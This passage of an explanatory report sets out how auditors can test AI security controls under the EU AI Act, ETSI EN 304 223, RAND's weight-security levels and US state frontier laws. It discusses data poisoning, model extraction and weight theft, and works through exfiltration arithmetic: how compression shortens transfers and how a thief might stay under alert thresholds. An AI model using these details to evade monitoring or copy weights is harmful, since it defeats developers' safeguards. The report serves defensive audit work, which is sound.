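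The auditor can collect some of the lender's own evidence again. The auditor watches an engineer export, directly from the storage system, the list of accounts that can read the weights, then compares it with the platform's record for that day. The auditor can then ask the engineer to give a test account access without a ticket. If the platform still shows the control as passed the next morning, the auditor can't rely on its record for the rest of the year.

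## Article 15 of the EU AI Act and ETSI EN 304 223

ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 are voluntary, and both let an organisation accept a risk that it considers small. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes resistance to certain attacks a legal condition for selling "high-risk" AI systems in the EU, but it sets no thresholds. European standards bodies are still writing the technical detail, but one of them, ETSI, has published a separate voluntary standard, EN 304 223, that auditors can already use.

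The hypothetical lender's current model is probably not high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. It doesn't mention sorting messages or drafting replies. But if the lender fine-tuned a second model on the same messages plus repayment records, and sold other lenders in the EU a credit score for each applicant, that model would be high-risk. The lender would be its provider, the Act's term for an organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

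### The wording of Article 15(5)

Paragraph 5 of the Act's Article 15, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, begins by requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This covers poisoning, since planted messages change the model's outputs, but not model theft, since a stolen model keeps working as before. The thief may also not be an unauthorised third party, because an employee who copies the weights is not a third party in the ordinary sense, and a client who harvests the model's answers has a valid key.

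The paragraph then requires technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. "Where appropriate", these must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning, meaning manipulation of the training data;
- model poisoning, meaning manipulation of pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples, meaning inputs designed to make the model err;
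- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

Article 15 doesn't name model theft. Extraction is covered only if it counts as a confidentiality attack, a term the Act doesn't define. The term could include attacks that reveal the model, or only attacks that reveal personal data in the training set. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give some support to the narrower reading. Recital 76 gives membership inference, which reveals whether someone's data was used in training, as an example of an attack but doesn't mention extraction. Recital 115 mentions model theft, but it concerns the separate duties of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models.

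The Act also defines model poisoning more narrowly than Vassilev and colleagues do. Its definition covers a backdoor in the model that the lender downloaded, but not an intruder who edits the finished weights. The general duty at the start of the paragraph covers the intruder.

"Where appropriate" lets a provider omit a measure that makes no sense for its system. If nobody outside the company could query the credit model, the lender could reasonably omit query limits. It could hardly justify omitting measures against poisoning while it trains on messages that anyone can send through its contact form. An auditor can ask for the reasoning in writing and check it against the facts.

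The five verbs are useful to an auditor because a filter on incoming messages covers only "prevent" and "detect". To respond, the lender would need a way to halt the next training run. To resolve the attack, it would need a clean earlier copy of the model and the data to retrain it. To control for undetected poison, it might have a person review unusually large loans.

### Evidence from Articles 10 and 12 and Annex IV

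Article 10, on data governance, requires the provider to manage how it sources, collects and prepares its data, including labelling and cleaning. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A fraudster's loan falsely labelled "repaid" is an error, so an auditor could raise poisoning under this article. But the examination Article 10 describes in most detail is for bias, and a provider could carry it out thoroughly without looking for tampering.

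Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the sale and let users monitor the system. In the Act, "risk" means harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which does not include losing a model to a competitor. The lender could therefore argue that it need not log everything an investigator would want after an extraction campaign. The provider must normally keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which may be too short if a backdoor is discovered after a year.

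Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation, which the provider must complete before the sale and keep for ten years. It includes:

- the provenance of the training data, and how the provider obtained and selected them;
- labelling and cleaning methods, such as the detection of outliers;
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
- the cybersecurity measures in place.

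An auditor can compare these statements with the systems they describe. If the lender's file mentions outlier detection, the training server's job logs should show that it ran before each round of fine-tuning and how many messages it removed. Smaller companies may use a simplified form of the documentation. The Act's 2026 amendments extend such relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

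The Act also requires the provider to tell its customers, in the instructions for use, what level of cybersecurity it tested for. The lender's clients can then ask for the test behind that statement.

### Harmonised standards and the draft prEN 18282

A provider can argue directly from the text of Article 15 that its measures are appropriate, or it can follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but a regulator can rebut this presumption with evidence.

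The intended standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), which CEN and CENELEC issued in May 2026 as a draft ("prEN"). CEN and CENELEC are two of the EU's three recognised standards bodies, and ETSI is the third. CEN's project page for the draft dates the public enquiry from 15 May to 14 July and lists a formal vote as a later stage.

That vote may not take place. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets urgent AI standards skip the vote after a positive enquiry, with comments from the enquiry deferred to the next version. If CEN and CENELEC use this measure for prEN 18282, an expert's objection that a poisoning test is too weak may not change the first edition.

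The Act leaves open whether confidentiality attacks include model extraction. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines them to include it, along with membership inference. If the final text keeps this definition, a provider that relies on the standard will have to consider extraction. A provider that doesn't rely on it could still argue that the Act's term excludes extraction, because a voluntary standard can't extend a legal duty.

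The draft gives weight theft less attention. According to a note to the definition, confidentiality attacks exploit a system's observable outputs, responses or interfaces, which doesn't describe copying a weight file from a server. The draft also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so meeting it would create no presumption of conformity for controls on who can read the weights.

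The draft extends data poisoning beyond the Act's wording to include data that a system retrieves while in use. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each kind of attack. "Control" here means only limiting an attack's consequences. Further clauses cover tests of resistance to poisoning, tests of confidentiality and acceptance criteria.

According to its scope, the draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate. These criteria will largely determine whether two auditors reach the same result. But the introduction lets providers substitute other measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as they justify the choice in the technical documentation. An auditor would then have to assess the justification, much as under ISO/IEC 42001.

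Logging has its own draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which also went to enquiry in May.

### Who carries out the assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment. For some systems this involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from August. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses for which the duties now apply from 2 December 2027.

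| System | Duties apply from | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment, education and most other uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Biometrics, where Annex III lists them | 2 December 2027 | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 | Whoever the law on that product requires |

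The credit model is in the first row, so the lender would do the conformity assessment itself. It would check its quality management system, technical documentation and development process, then sign a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to see the poisoning checks before the sale, although a regulator can demand the documents afterwards. The resulting CE mark is therefore not an independent auditor's opinion.

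If prEN 18282 were delayed, the lender could still assess itself, but only against the general wording of Article 15. A company selling biometric identification would need a notified body to assess its system if neither a harmonised standard nor a Commission specification existed.

The European Union clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component to a product does not automatically require assessment by a notified body. A manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the law on that product allows it. Under certain conditions, notified bodies that already assess these products may also assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin, so a body that wants to continue will need a designation under the AI Act.

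Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. An auditor who receives such a declaration should therefore check whether the assessment behind it covered poisoned training data.

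A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment generally don't count as substantial. If the lender described its quarterly fine-tuning in advance, a single assessment could cover a dozen successive models, any of which might be poisoned even if the first was not. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that change through retraining. Its specification TS 104 008 sets out a method for automated, continuing assessment. For the lender, this could mean running the same backdoor and extraction tests on each new model and blocking the release of any that fails.

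### ETSI EN 304 223 and its origin in the UK

EN 304 223 began with a voluntary UK code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which the government consulted on in 2024 and published in January 2025. Cadzow (2025), in slides on ETSI's work, describes ETSI's first version, TS 104 223, as based on that consultation. ETSI (2025) announced TS 104 223 in April 2025, with 13 principles divided into 72 items that an organisation can track.

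ETSI adopted the revised text as a European standard in December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) still refers to "the voluntary Code" in one passage, although it contains no code. The UK will in turn update its code to match the standard, according to Wired-Gov, a site that republishes British government news.

Meeting EN 304 223 appears to create no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. European standards are not automatically harmonised, and the Estonian standards catalogue lists no directive or regulation in its entry for this one, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Records of meeting the standard may still serve as evidence.

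In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An organisation can ignore every "should" and still claim to conform, so the verb determines whether a control against model theft or data poisoning is mandatory. The lender holds all three of the roles ETSI addresses: developers, who create or adapt models; system operators, who run them; and data custodians, who control the data.

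| Subject | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Document how the developer obtained the data, where they came from and how the model uses them (5.2.4-2) | Record at least the source, such as the page's address, and the date and time (5.2.4-2.1) |
| Training data in general | Keep an audit trail for datasets (5.1.2-3); check and sanitise data (5.2.1-4.1) | Name the sources, including fine-tuning data and feedback (5.2.4-1.1) |
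| Weights | Give confidential weights proportionate protection (5.2.1-4.2); publish hashes of components that others receive (5.2.4-1.2) | Be able to restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1) |
| External API | Apply controls against attacks through the API (5.2.2-2) | Check whether outputs let users reverse engineer the model (5.2.5-4) |
| Logs | Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | Analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches (5.4.2-2) |
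| Testing | Test security before release (5.2.5-1) | Use independent testers (5.2.5-2.1) |

ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, "if at all", so provenance records are meant to help trace poisoned data, not prevent poisoning. Suppose a website reports that an attacker controlled some of its pages from 3 to 10 March. A developer who recorded the URL and time of every download can find the affected documents in minutes. A developer who recorded only "web crawl, spring" has arguably met the requirement, but has to discard everything from that site or guess which documents were affected. Even the recommended record contains no hash, so it wouldn't show whether someone later changed the stored text.

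The strictest provenance provision covers only public data, so it doesn't apply to customers' messages, which are the lender's main weakness. The lender must keep an audit trail for the dataset containing these messages, but ETSI only recommends that the documentation name the sources. The requirement to check and sanitise data is more useful. It applies again when a developer revises a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, which arguably covers every quarterly round. Like the HITRUST certification, it sets no sample size or detection rate.

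**Weights.** ETSI's only requirement specific to weights is "proportionate" protection, and it applies only if the weights are confidential. An auditor would start with the asset inventory and access controls that ETSI requires elsewhere, then decide whether they suit the model's value. If any engineer could copy the credit model without approval, few auditors would call the protection proportionate. It is harder to tell from the text whether approved engineers should also need a second person's consent. The requirement to publish hashes doesn't cover the lender's own weights because its clients never receive them, but the lender could use hashes from the original developer to check the model it downloaded.

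**API access.** ETSI come closer to naming extraction than the AI Act does. Their example of a suitable control is a limit on the access rate, which makes it harder to reverse engineer the model or to poison it quickly. The lender's daily limits would qualify, but on a literal reading a limit of five million requests might too, and ETSI don't mention attackers who spread their queries over many accounts. ETSI only recommend checking whether an attacker could work out the model from its outputs. A provider could therefore return fraud scores to eight decimal places, never test what an attacker could calculate from them, and still conform if its other controls satisfied the auditor.

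The provisions on logs differ in the same way. The lender's gateway would probably fail because it records only refused requests, and accepted requests are user actions too. It would pass if it logged all requests, even if nobody read the log.

ETSI names TS 104 216 as the companion specification for assessing whether systems conform to EN 304 223. According to Wired-Gov, it was still in development in January 2026. *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025) gives examples of implementation, which can help an auditor judge what is normal but are not criteria for passing. Without agreed test methods, an auditor who reports that a company meets EN 304 223 should state how they tested each provision.

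### Vague duties and flexible ones

The recitals to the EU's 2026 regulation state that complying with the AI Act was more burdensome than expected, partly because standards were late. Without those standards, providers had no agreed way to show that their measures were "appropriate" under Article 15.

One response is to turn the article into yes-or-no questions. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, asks for instance whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. Two auditors should agree on the answers. But a provider that tested its model with 50 queries and one that used 150,000 would both answer yes, so the questions don't make the vague part of the duty more precise.

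The main arguments for broad wording are proportionality and the speed of change. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, finds "some element of proportionality" in Article 15(5) because the measures must suit the risks and circumstances. A hospital's diagnostic system and a small lender's credit model don't need the same defences. CEN-CENELEC add in the draft of prEN 18282 that security techniques for AI are still evolving and are more mature for some kinds of system than others. A numerical limit in the Act could become obsolete as quickly as one in HITRUST's certificate would have.

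That is a good argument against putting numbers in the Act, which took about eight months to amend even on a fast track. It is a weaker argument against putting them in standards, which experts can revise more easily, or in the provider's own documentation. The lender could set a detection rate for planted messages. It could also limit how often a copy of the model, trained on a month of permitted queries, may agree with the original on new applications. A regulator could dispute the figures, and an auditor could test them.

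### Audits before December 2027

Until 2 December 2027, an auditor can't find the lender in breach of Article 15 over its credit model. But the lender can already commission an audit against EN 304 223 or compare its controls with the draft standard prEN 18282. A report on that comparison should give the version of the draft, because the final text may differ.

The lender can also have an auditor test a trial version of its Annex IV documentation. The auditor might pick 25 messages from the latest training set and ask for each one's sender, arrival time and any label changes. If the lender can't produce these details for messages it received last month, it is unlikely to produce them for older ones.

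Recording provenance is the most urgent of these preparations. The credit model on sale in December 2027 will have been trained partly on messages that arrived in 2026. The lender can add a rate limit or rewrite a policy shortly before the deadline, but it may be unable to trace a message later if it didn't record the source on arrival.

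## Protecting model weights at frontier AI developers

ETSI's standard calls for "proportionate" protection of confidential weights. What counts as proportionate is hard to judge at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, because the thief may work for a foreign intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, describes the security needed to stop attackers of different strengths.

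### Why encryption doesn't protect a running model

A frontier model's weights result from a large investment in computing, data and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights can use the model without making that investment and without being monitored by the developer. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which may be apparent from the structure of the file, and hardware to run the model. RAND estimated that running it would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

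A developer's research ideas are also valuable, but they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of them on. A terabyte of weights is too large to memorise, so a defender can at least monitor for the file leaving.

Developers usually encrypt the weights in storage ("at rest"), which protects them from a thief who steals a disk or copies the file without the key. But running the model on encrypted weights is impractical, so when the service starts, the server obtains the key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of its accelerators, the chips that run the model. Without further protection, the weights stay there unencrypted for as long as the service runs. An intruder who controls the server can copy them from memory or request the key as the legitimate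 program does. An auditor who confirms only that the developer encrypts the stored file has therefore not tested whether the weights are protected while the service runs.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels based on which attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

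| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, a log of who opened the weights, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few central copies, software that lets staff use the weights without reading them, approval by several people |
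| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outbound data, confidential computing, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and many thought organisations already had many of the lower-level measures. They disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

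The levels are based on expert judgement, and RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An auditor can use the lists to find gaps but can't certify a developer as "SL3". RAND also warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. An average score like HITRUST's would be particularly misleading here, because one unguarded copy is enough for a thief to steal the weights.

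### Plans for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, so assessors who know the catalogue can see what the draft adds. It covers only measures that developers must start years ahead, such as secure buildings and new chips.

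Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no outside connections. Isolated "weight enclaves" inside it hold every system that reads the weights. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only tested, signed code. A physical limit on the bandwidth of its outbound connection is meant to prevent theft even if the other defences fail. Anything too large to send over that connection has to travel on encrypted drives. The draft leaves open whether this would make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

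RAND's 2024 report covers only theft. The task force also wants to protect models from tampering, so its draft requires developers to isolate and screen outside data before use. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not enough against sophisticated attackers.

A network without outside connections can't serve customers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities for running finished models, with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach that level. These are all plans, so an auditor can use them to question a developer's preparations but has no finished example to compare those preparations with.

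### Limits on outbound data

An outbound limit restricts how much data a thief can take after getting in, while most security measures try to keep the thief out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

For SL4, RAND suggests limiting all outbound connections combined to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. A requirement for a research cluster with a one-terabyte weights file might read:

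The head of infrastructure limits all traffic leaving the cluster to 1.6 kilobytes a second, about 50 gigabytes a year, with a network device that software on the cluster cannot reconfigure. A separate meter records the amount sent each hour. If more than 100 megabytes leaves in a day, a security analyst investigates by the end of the next working day. Every quarter, a team that does not run the cluster tries to send out a file of random data and records how much gets through.

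The auditor would compare the meter's total with the limit, read the analyst's investigations and watch one of the quarterly tests. The device limits only the connections that pass through it, so the auditor also needs to walk through the building and trace the cables, and drives leaving the site need a separate log.

At 50 gigabytes a year, a thief would need 20 years to transfer the complete file, but could shorten the transfer by compressing the file first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates the thief's chance of success as (1 − p)^T, where p is the daily chance of detection and T is the number of days the transfer takes. The table assumes that p is 1% and that the thief can use the entire link.

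| What the thief sends | Size | Time to leave | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete file, 16 bits per weight | 1,000 GB | 20 years | Practically zero |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 250 GB | 5 years | About 1 in 90 million |
| Weights compressed 16 times | 62.5 GB | 15 months | 1% |
| Weights compressed 100 times | 10 GB | 73 days | 48% |

Brown and colleagues tested their method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced groups of weights with references to a shared list of typical values, then trained the model further to recover lost accuracy, which a thief could do after the theft. At 1.15 bits per weight, the retrained model's accuracy on a general knowledge test was only 1.6% lower than the original's. They infer that larger models would compress further, partly because a 70-billion-parameter model's compressed weights closely matched the originals.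 The 73 days in the table are therefore less certain than the 15 months. A developer should still base the limit on the compressed size, and review the limit when compression improves.

An auditor should also add up how much data any exceptions to the limit allow out. For SL3, RAND suggests keeping one type of research access below 1% of the weights per year. Its example is a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher, with up to 50 accounts in total. If everyone used the full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte file. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could send out the 62.5-gigabyte version in less than six weeks.

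A useful limit is much harder to set for a public service. In Brown and colleagues' text-only scenario, each user receives ten pages of 500 words a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A million users would receive 30 gigabytes a day and exhaust the annual limit of 50 gigabytes on the second day. If the developer raised the limit to match this traffic, a thief who could hide data in 1% of it would need about seven months to send the 62.5-gigabyte version. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about outbound limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate use. By this arithmetic, the usefulness of a limit seems to depend on the server, since a research cluster may need to send out very little.

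*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing text before sending it, which would allow a tighter limit on outgoing data because weights are generally harder to compress than text. The most capable model could also send only short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every outgoing message to an incoming request, so that a compromised server can't start sending data on its own.

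The hypothetical lender could not use RAND's percentage. Its weights file is only 16 gigabytes, so a 5% limit would be 800 megabytes a year. If the lender sends 60,000 two-kilobyte answers a day, it would reach that limit within a week.

### Approval by two people

Two-person approval is meant to stop a single dishonest employee, or an intruder with one employee's password, from copying the weights. At SL3, RAND recommends that at least two people approve each change to sensitive code, and that several, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights. It suggests allowing no more than 20 people to make such copies. Some of its experts wanted to limit all access to the weights to a few dozen people, but others considered that unnecessary or impractical.

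An auditable version might read:

The system copies the weights, or changes the code that handles them, only after two people other than the requester approve the request with their own hardware keys. A code change takes effect no sooner than 24 hours after the request. The system records every copy, change and approval in a log that its administrators cannot edit. The chief information security officer reviews and signs the list of approvers every month.

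The 24-hour wait comes from RAND's SL4. It gives other staff time to notice a malicious change that an intruder who had taken over several employees' computers could otherwise propose and approve overnight.

Full copies of a frontier model should be rare enough for the auditor to examine every one. The list of copies has to come from the storage system, not from the approved requests, and should include backups and transfers to new data centres. The auditor can then ask an engineer to try to copy a harmless test file with only one approval, to approve their own request, and to open the file without using the approval system. If the system has an emergency override, as many do, the auditor should examine each use of it.

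Timestamps give some indication of whether the approvers considered each request, since a manager who approves every request within five seconds is probably not reading the requests. Two people can still conspire, so RAND combines approval with background checks and monitoring.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing addresses the weakness that encryption at rest leaves open. A special area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, keeps data hidden from the rest of the computer, including its operating system and administrators. Before sending the weights there, the developer needs to know that the environment is genuine and which program it is running. Remote attestation provides this evidence, typically in the following steps:

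1. The chip calculates a hash of the program it has loaded.
2. The environment generates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves it.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the hash and the public key, using another key that the manufacturer built into the hardware.
4. A separate verification service checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs.
5. If both are correct, the service encrypts the weights so that only the private key inside the environment can unlock them.

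The developer could turn this into a requirement:

Servers decrypt the weights only in a trusted execution environment that has passed remote attestation. The head of platform security adds a program to the approved list after two engineers review its source code. The verification service logs every request and refusal, and the head of platform security keeps the logs for two years.

The auditor would obtain a list of every server that ran the model during the year and match it to the attestation log. A server that ran the model without an attestation is an exception. The auditor can also have an engineer rebuild an approved program from its source code and compare its hash with that of the approved version. The engineer can then change one character in a test copy and confirm that the verification service does not release the weights to it.

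A program with a matching hash can still be unsafe. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight by its position. It looks harmless, but someone who runs it enough times can copy the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current systems cannot stop an attacker from combining individually authorised operations. The auditor therefore needs to see what the reviewers looked for in the source code.

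The hardware also has gaps. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important but considered it not yet ready for production use on AI chips. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depended on the host computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. They add that manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks. An auditor's finding should name the chip and list what its manufacturer excludes from its threat model, because a passed attestation test is little evidence of protection against someone who can open the server.

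### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate". Article 55's duties are separate from those for high-risk systems.

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers comply. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the code's security measures are meant to prevent unauthorised release, access and theft throughout a model's life.

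ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that suitable measures depend on the "Security Goal" the developer specifies. These measures include protecting unreleased parameters, preventing unauthorised network access and guarding against insiders. A developer could presumably express its goal in RAND's terms, as protection against criminal syndicates or states. An auditor could then ask whether the measures match that attacker.

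The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds that suitable measures will often have to be at least state of the art. This lets the standard rise without new legislation, but an auditor has to establish what was state of the art on the date of the assessment. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model if a more capable one is already available for public download. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect against dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't account for the commercial loss from a theft.

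### State laws in the US

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, respectively). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm analysis, finds that the laws' core requirements are substantially the same. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, cybersecurity for model weights. They must also publish a report when they deploy a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

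Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent audits as the main difference between Illinois's rules and those of California and New York. Illinois requires the audits every year, while the other two states don't require them.

| Regime | Duty concerning weights | Who checks | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | Adequate cybersecurity; under the Code, measures that meet a stated security goal | The Commission's AI Office | Summaries where necessary; full reports go to the AI Office |
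| California, SB 53 | A framework that covers the security of weights | State authorities; no mandatory independent audit | The framework and reports on new models |
| New York, RAISE Act | Substantially the same as California | State authorities; no mandatory independent audit | Substantially the same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Substantially the same, with annual proof of compliance from 2028 | An independent auditor and state authorities | The framework, reports on new models, an audit summary and a redacted audit report |

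The engrossed text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, shows what such an audit would involve. It covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 calculations, so it would not apply to the lender. From 1 January 2028, a covered developer must describe in its framework how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same duty in the signed law.

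The bill doesn't define "unreleased". The word probably covers any weights that the developer hasn't published, including the weights of models that customers use through an API. But a developer could argue that it covers only models that nobody outside the company can use yet. The auditor should settle this with the developer before choosing which servers to examine.

The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain material deviations and assess internal controls in detail. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must follow its own framework, so the auditor can test every specific promise in it. However, the law sets no minimum security level. Exceeding a promised 50-gigabyte limit is a deviation the auditor can report, but a promise of "strong network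 controls" gives the auditor little to test. The ban on materially false or misleading statements might deter exaggeration, but it doesn't require developers to promise more.

A theft may also go unreported. Under the engrossed text, unauthorised access to weights or their exfiltration is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* likewise refers to "certain" unauthorised access. If a foreign agency copied a model and nobody had yet been hurt, the theft alone would not trigger the 72-hour reporting deadline. The agency might use the model for months before a death or injury triggered it.

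Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum penalty starts at $1 million and rises to $3 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue, so the published findings may be a stronger incentive than the fine.

### What developers claim

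*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites a 2025 statement by Anthropic that it limits outbound traffic to protect its weights. The company's statement is not an independent test. To check the claim, an auditor would need to know which models and data centres the limit covers, how the limit compares with the compressed size of the weights, and how much data got out in the last test.

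Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing to their draft, but note that the people listed do not necessarily endorse it. The staff's involvement suggests that both companies take the highest level seriously, but not that either has reached it. If a developer claims to meet one of RAND's levels, a client should ask who compared its measures with RAND's list and which listed measures were missing.

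### Publishing evidence without helping thieves

Developers have good reason not to publish all of this evidence. A thief who knew that transfers above 100 megabytes a day triggered an alert could avoid detection by sending 95. A foreign agency with a list of the 20 people who can copy the weights would know whom to bribe. Some defences work only if they are secret, such as a fake weights file that triggers an alert when someone opens it. RAND accepts that developers can't responsibly share everything about their security with outsiders.

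An auditor can examine evidence without publishing it. The Illinois bill entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, keep the material confidential and accept limits on copying and note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. If the state obtains a copy of the unredacted report, that copy is exempt from Illinois' freedom of information law.

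High-risk industries offer some precedent. A RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards treats verification and enforcement as separate necessities, alongside clear requirements and capable institutions. An inspector whose findings have no consequences provides only verification.

Confidential review still makes the auditor a target, because a detailed report on a developer's defences would be valuable to a thief. Keeping the evidence on the developer's premises reduces that danger, but if the auditor can't take notes, nobody may be able to check the findings later. The developer could instead keep the auditor's working papers in a sealed archive on site, where a regulator or the next auditor could read them.

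The published report can also be more informative than an opinion alone. It could state that testers with an ordinary employee's access tried to send out a dummy weights file at three sites and succeeded at one, and that the developer corrected the fault in 12 days. It could also give the number of unapproved copies and the share of servers that passed attestation. These details would tell a client a good deal without revealing the location of the fault or the alert threshold to a thief.

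## A worked audit: evidence for each control and its limits

A small company can show its auditor many things that a frontier developer would have to keep secret. The hypothetical lender hires an outside auditor to examine six controls over one calendar year. All figures about the lender and its audit are invented.

The lender has closed some earlier gaps. Its gateway now logs accepted requests as well as refused ones, a program compares requests across accounts, and staff need approval to change the training data. The lender's 38 clients have 62 API keys, and nine servers hold copies of its 16-gigabyte weights file. During the year, staff made 1,200 changes to the training dataset, such as adding a batch of messages or correcting fraud labels, and the training servers completed seven jobs.

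### Six controls

The exceptions in the table are examples of what the auditor might find.

| Control and requirement | Population | Evidence requested | Test | Plausible exception | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
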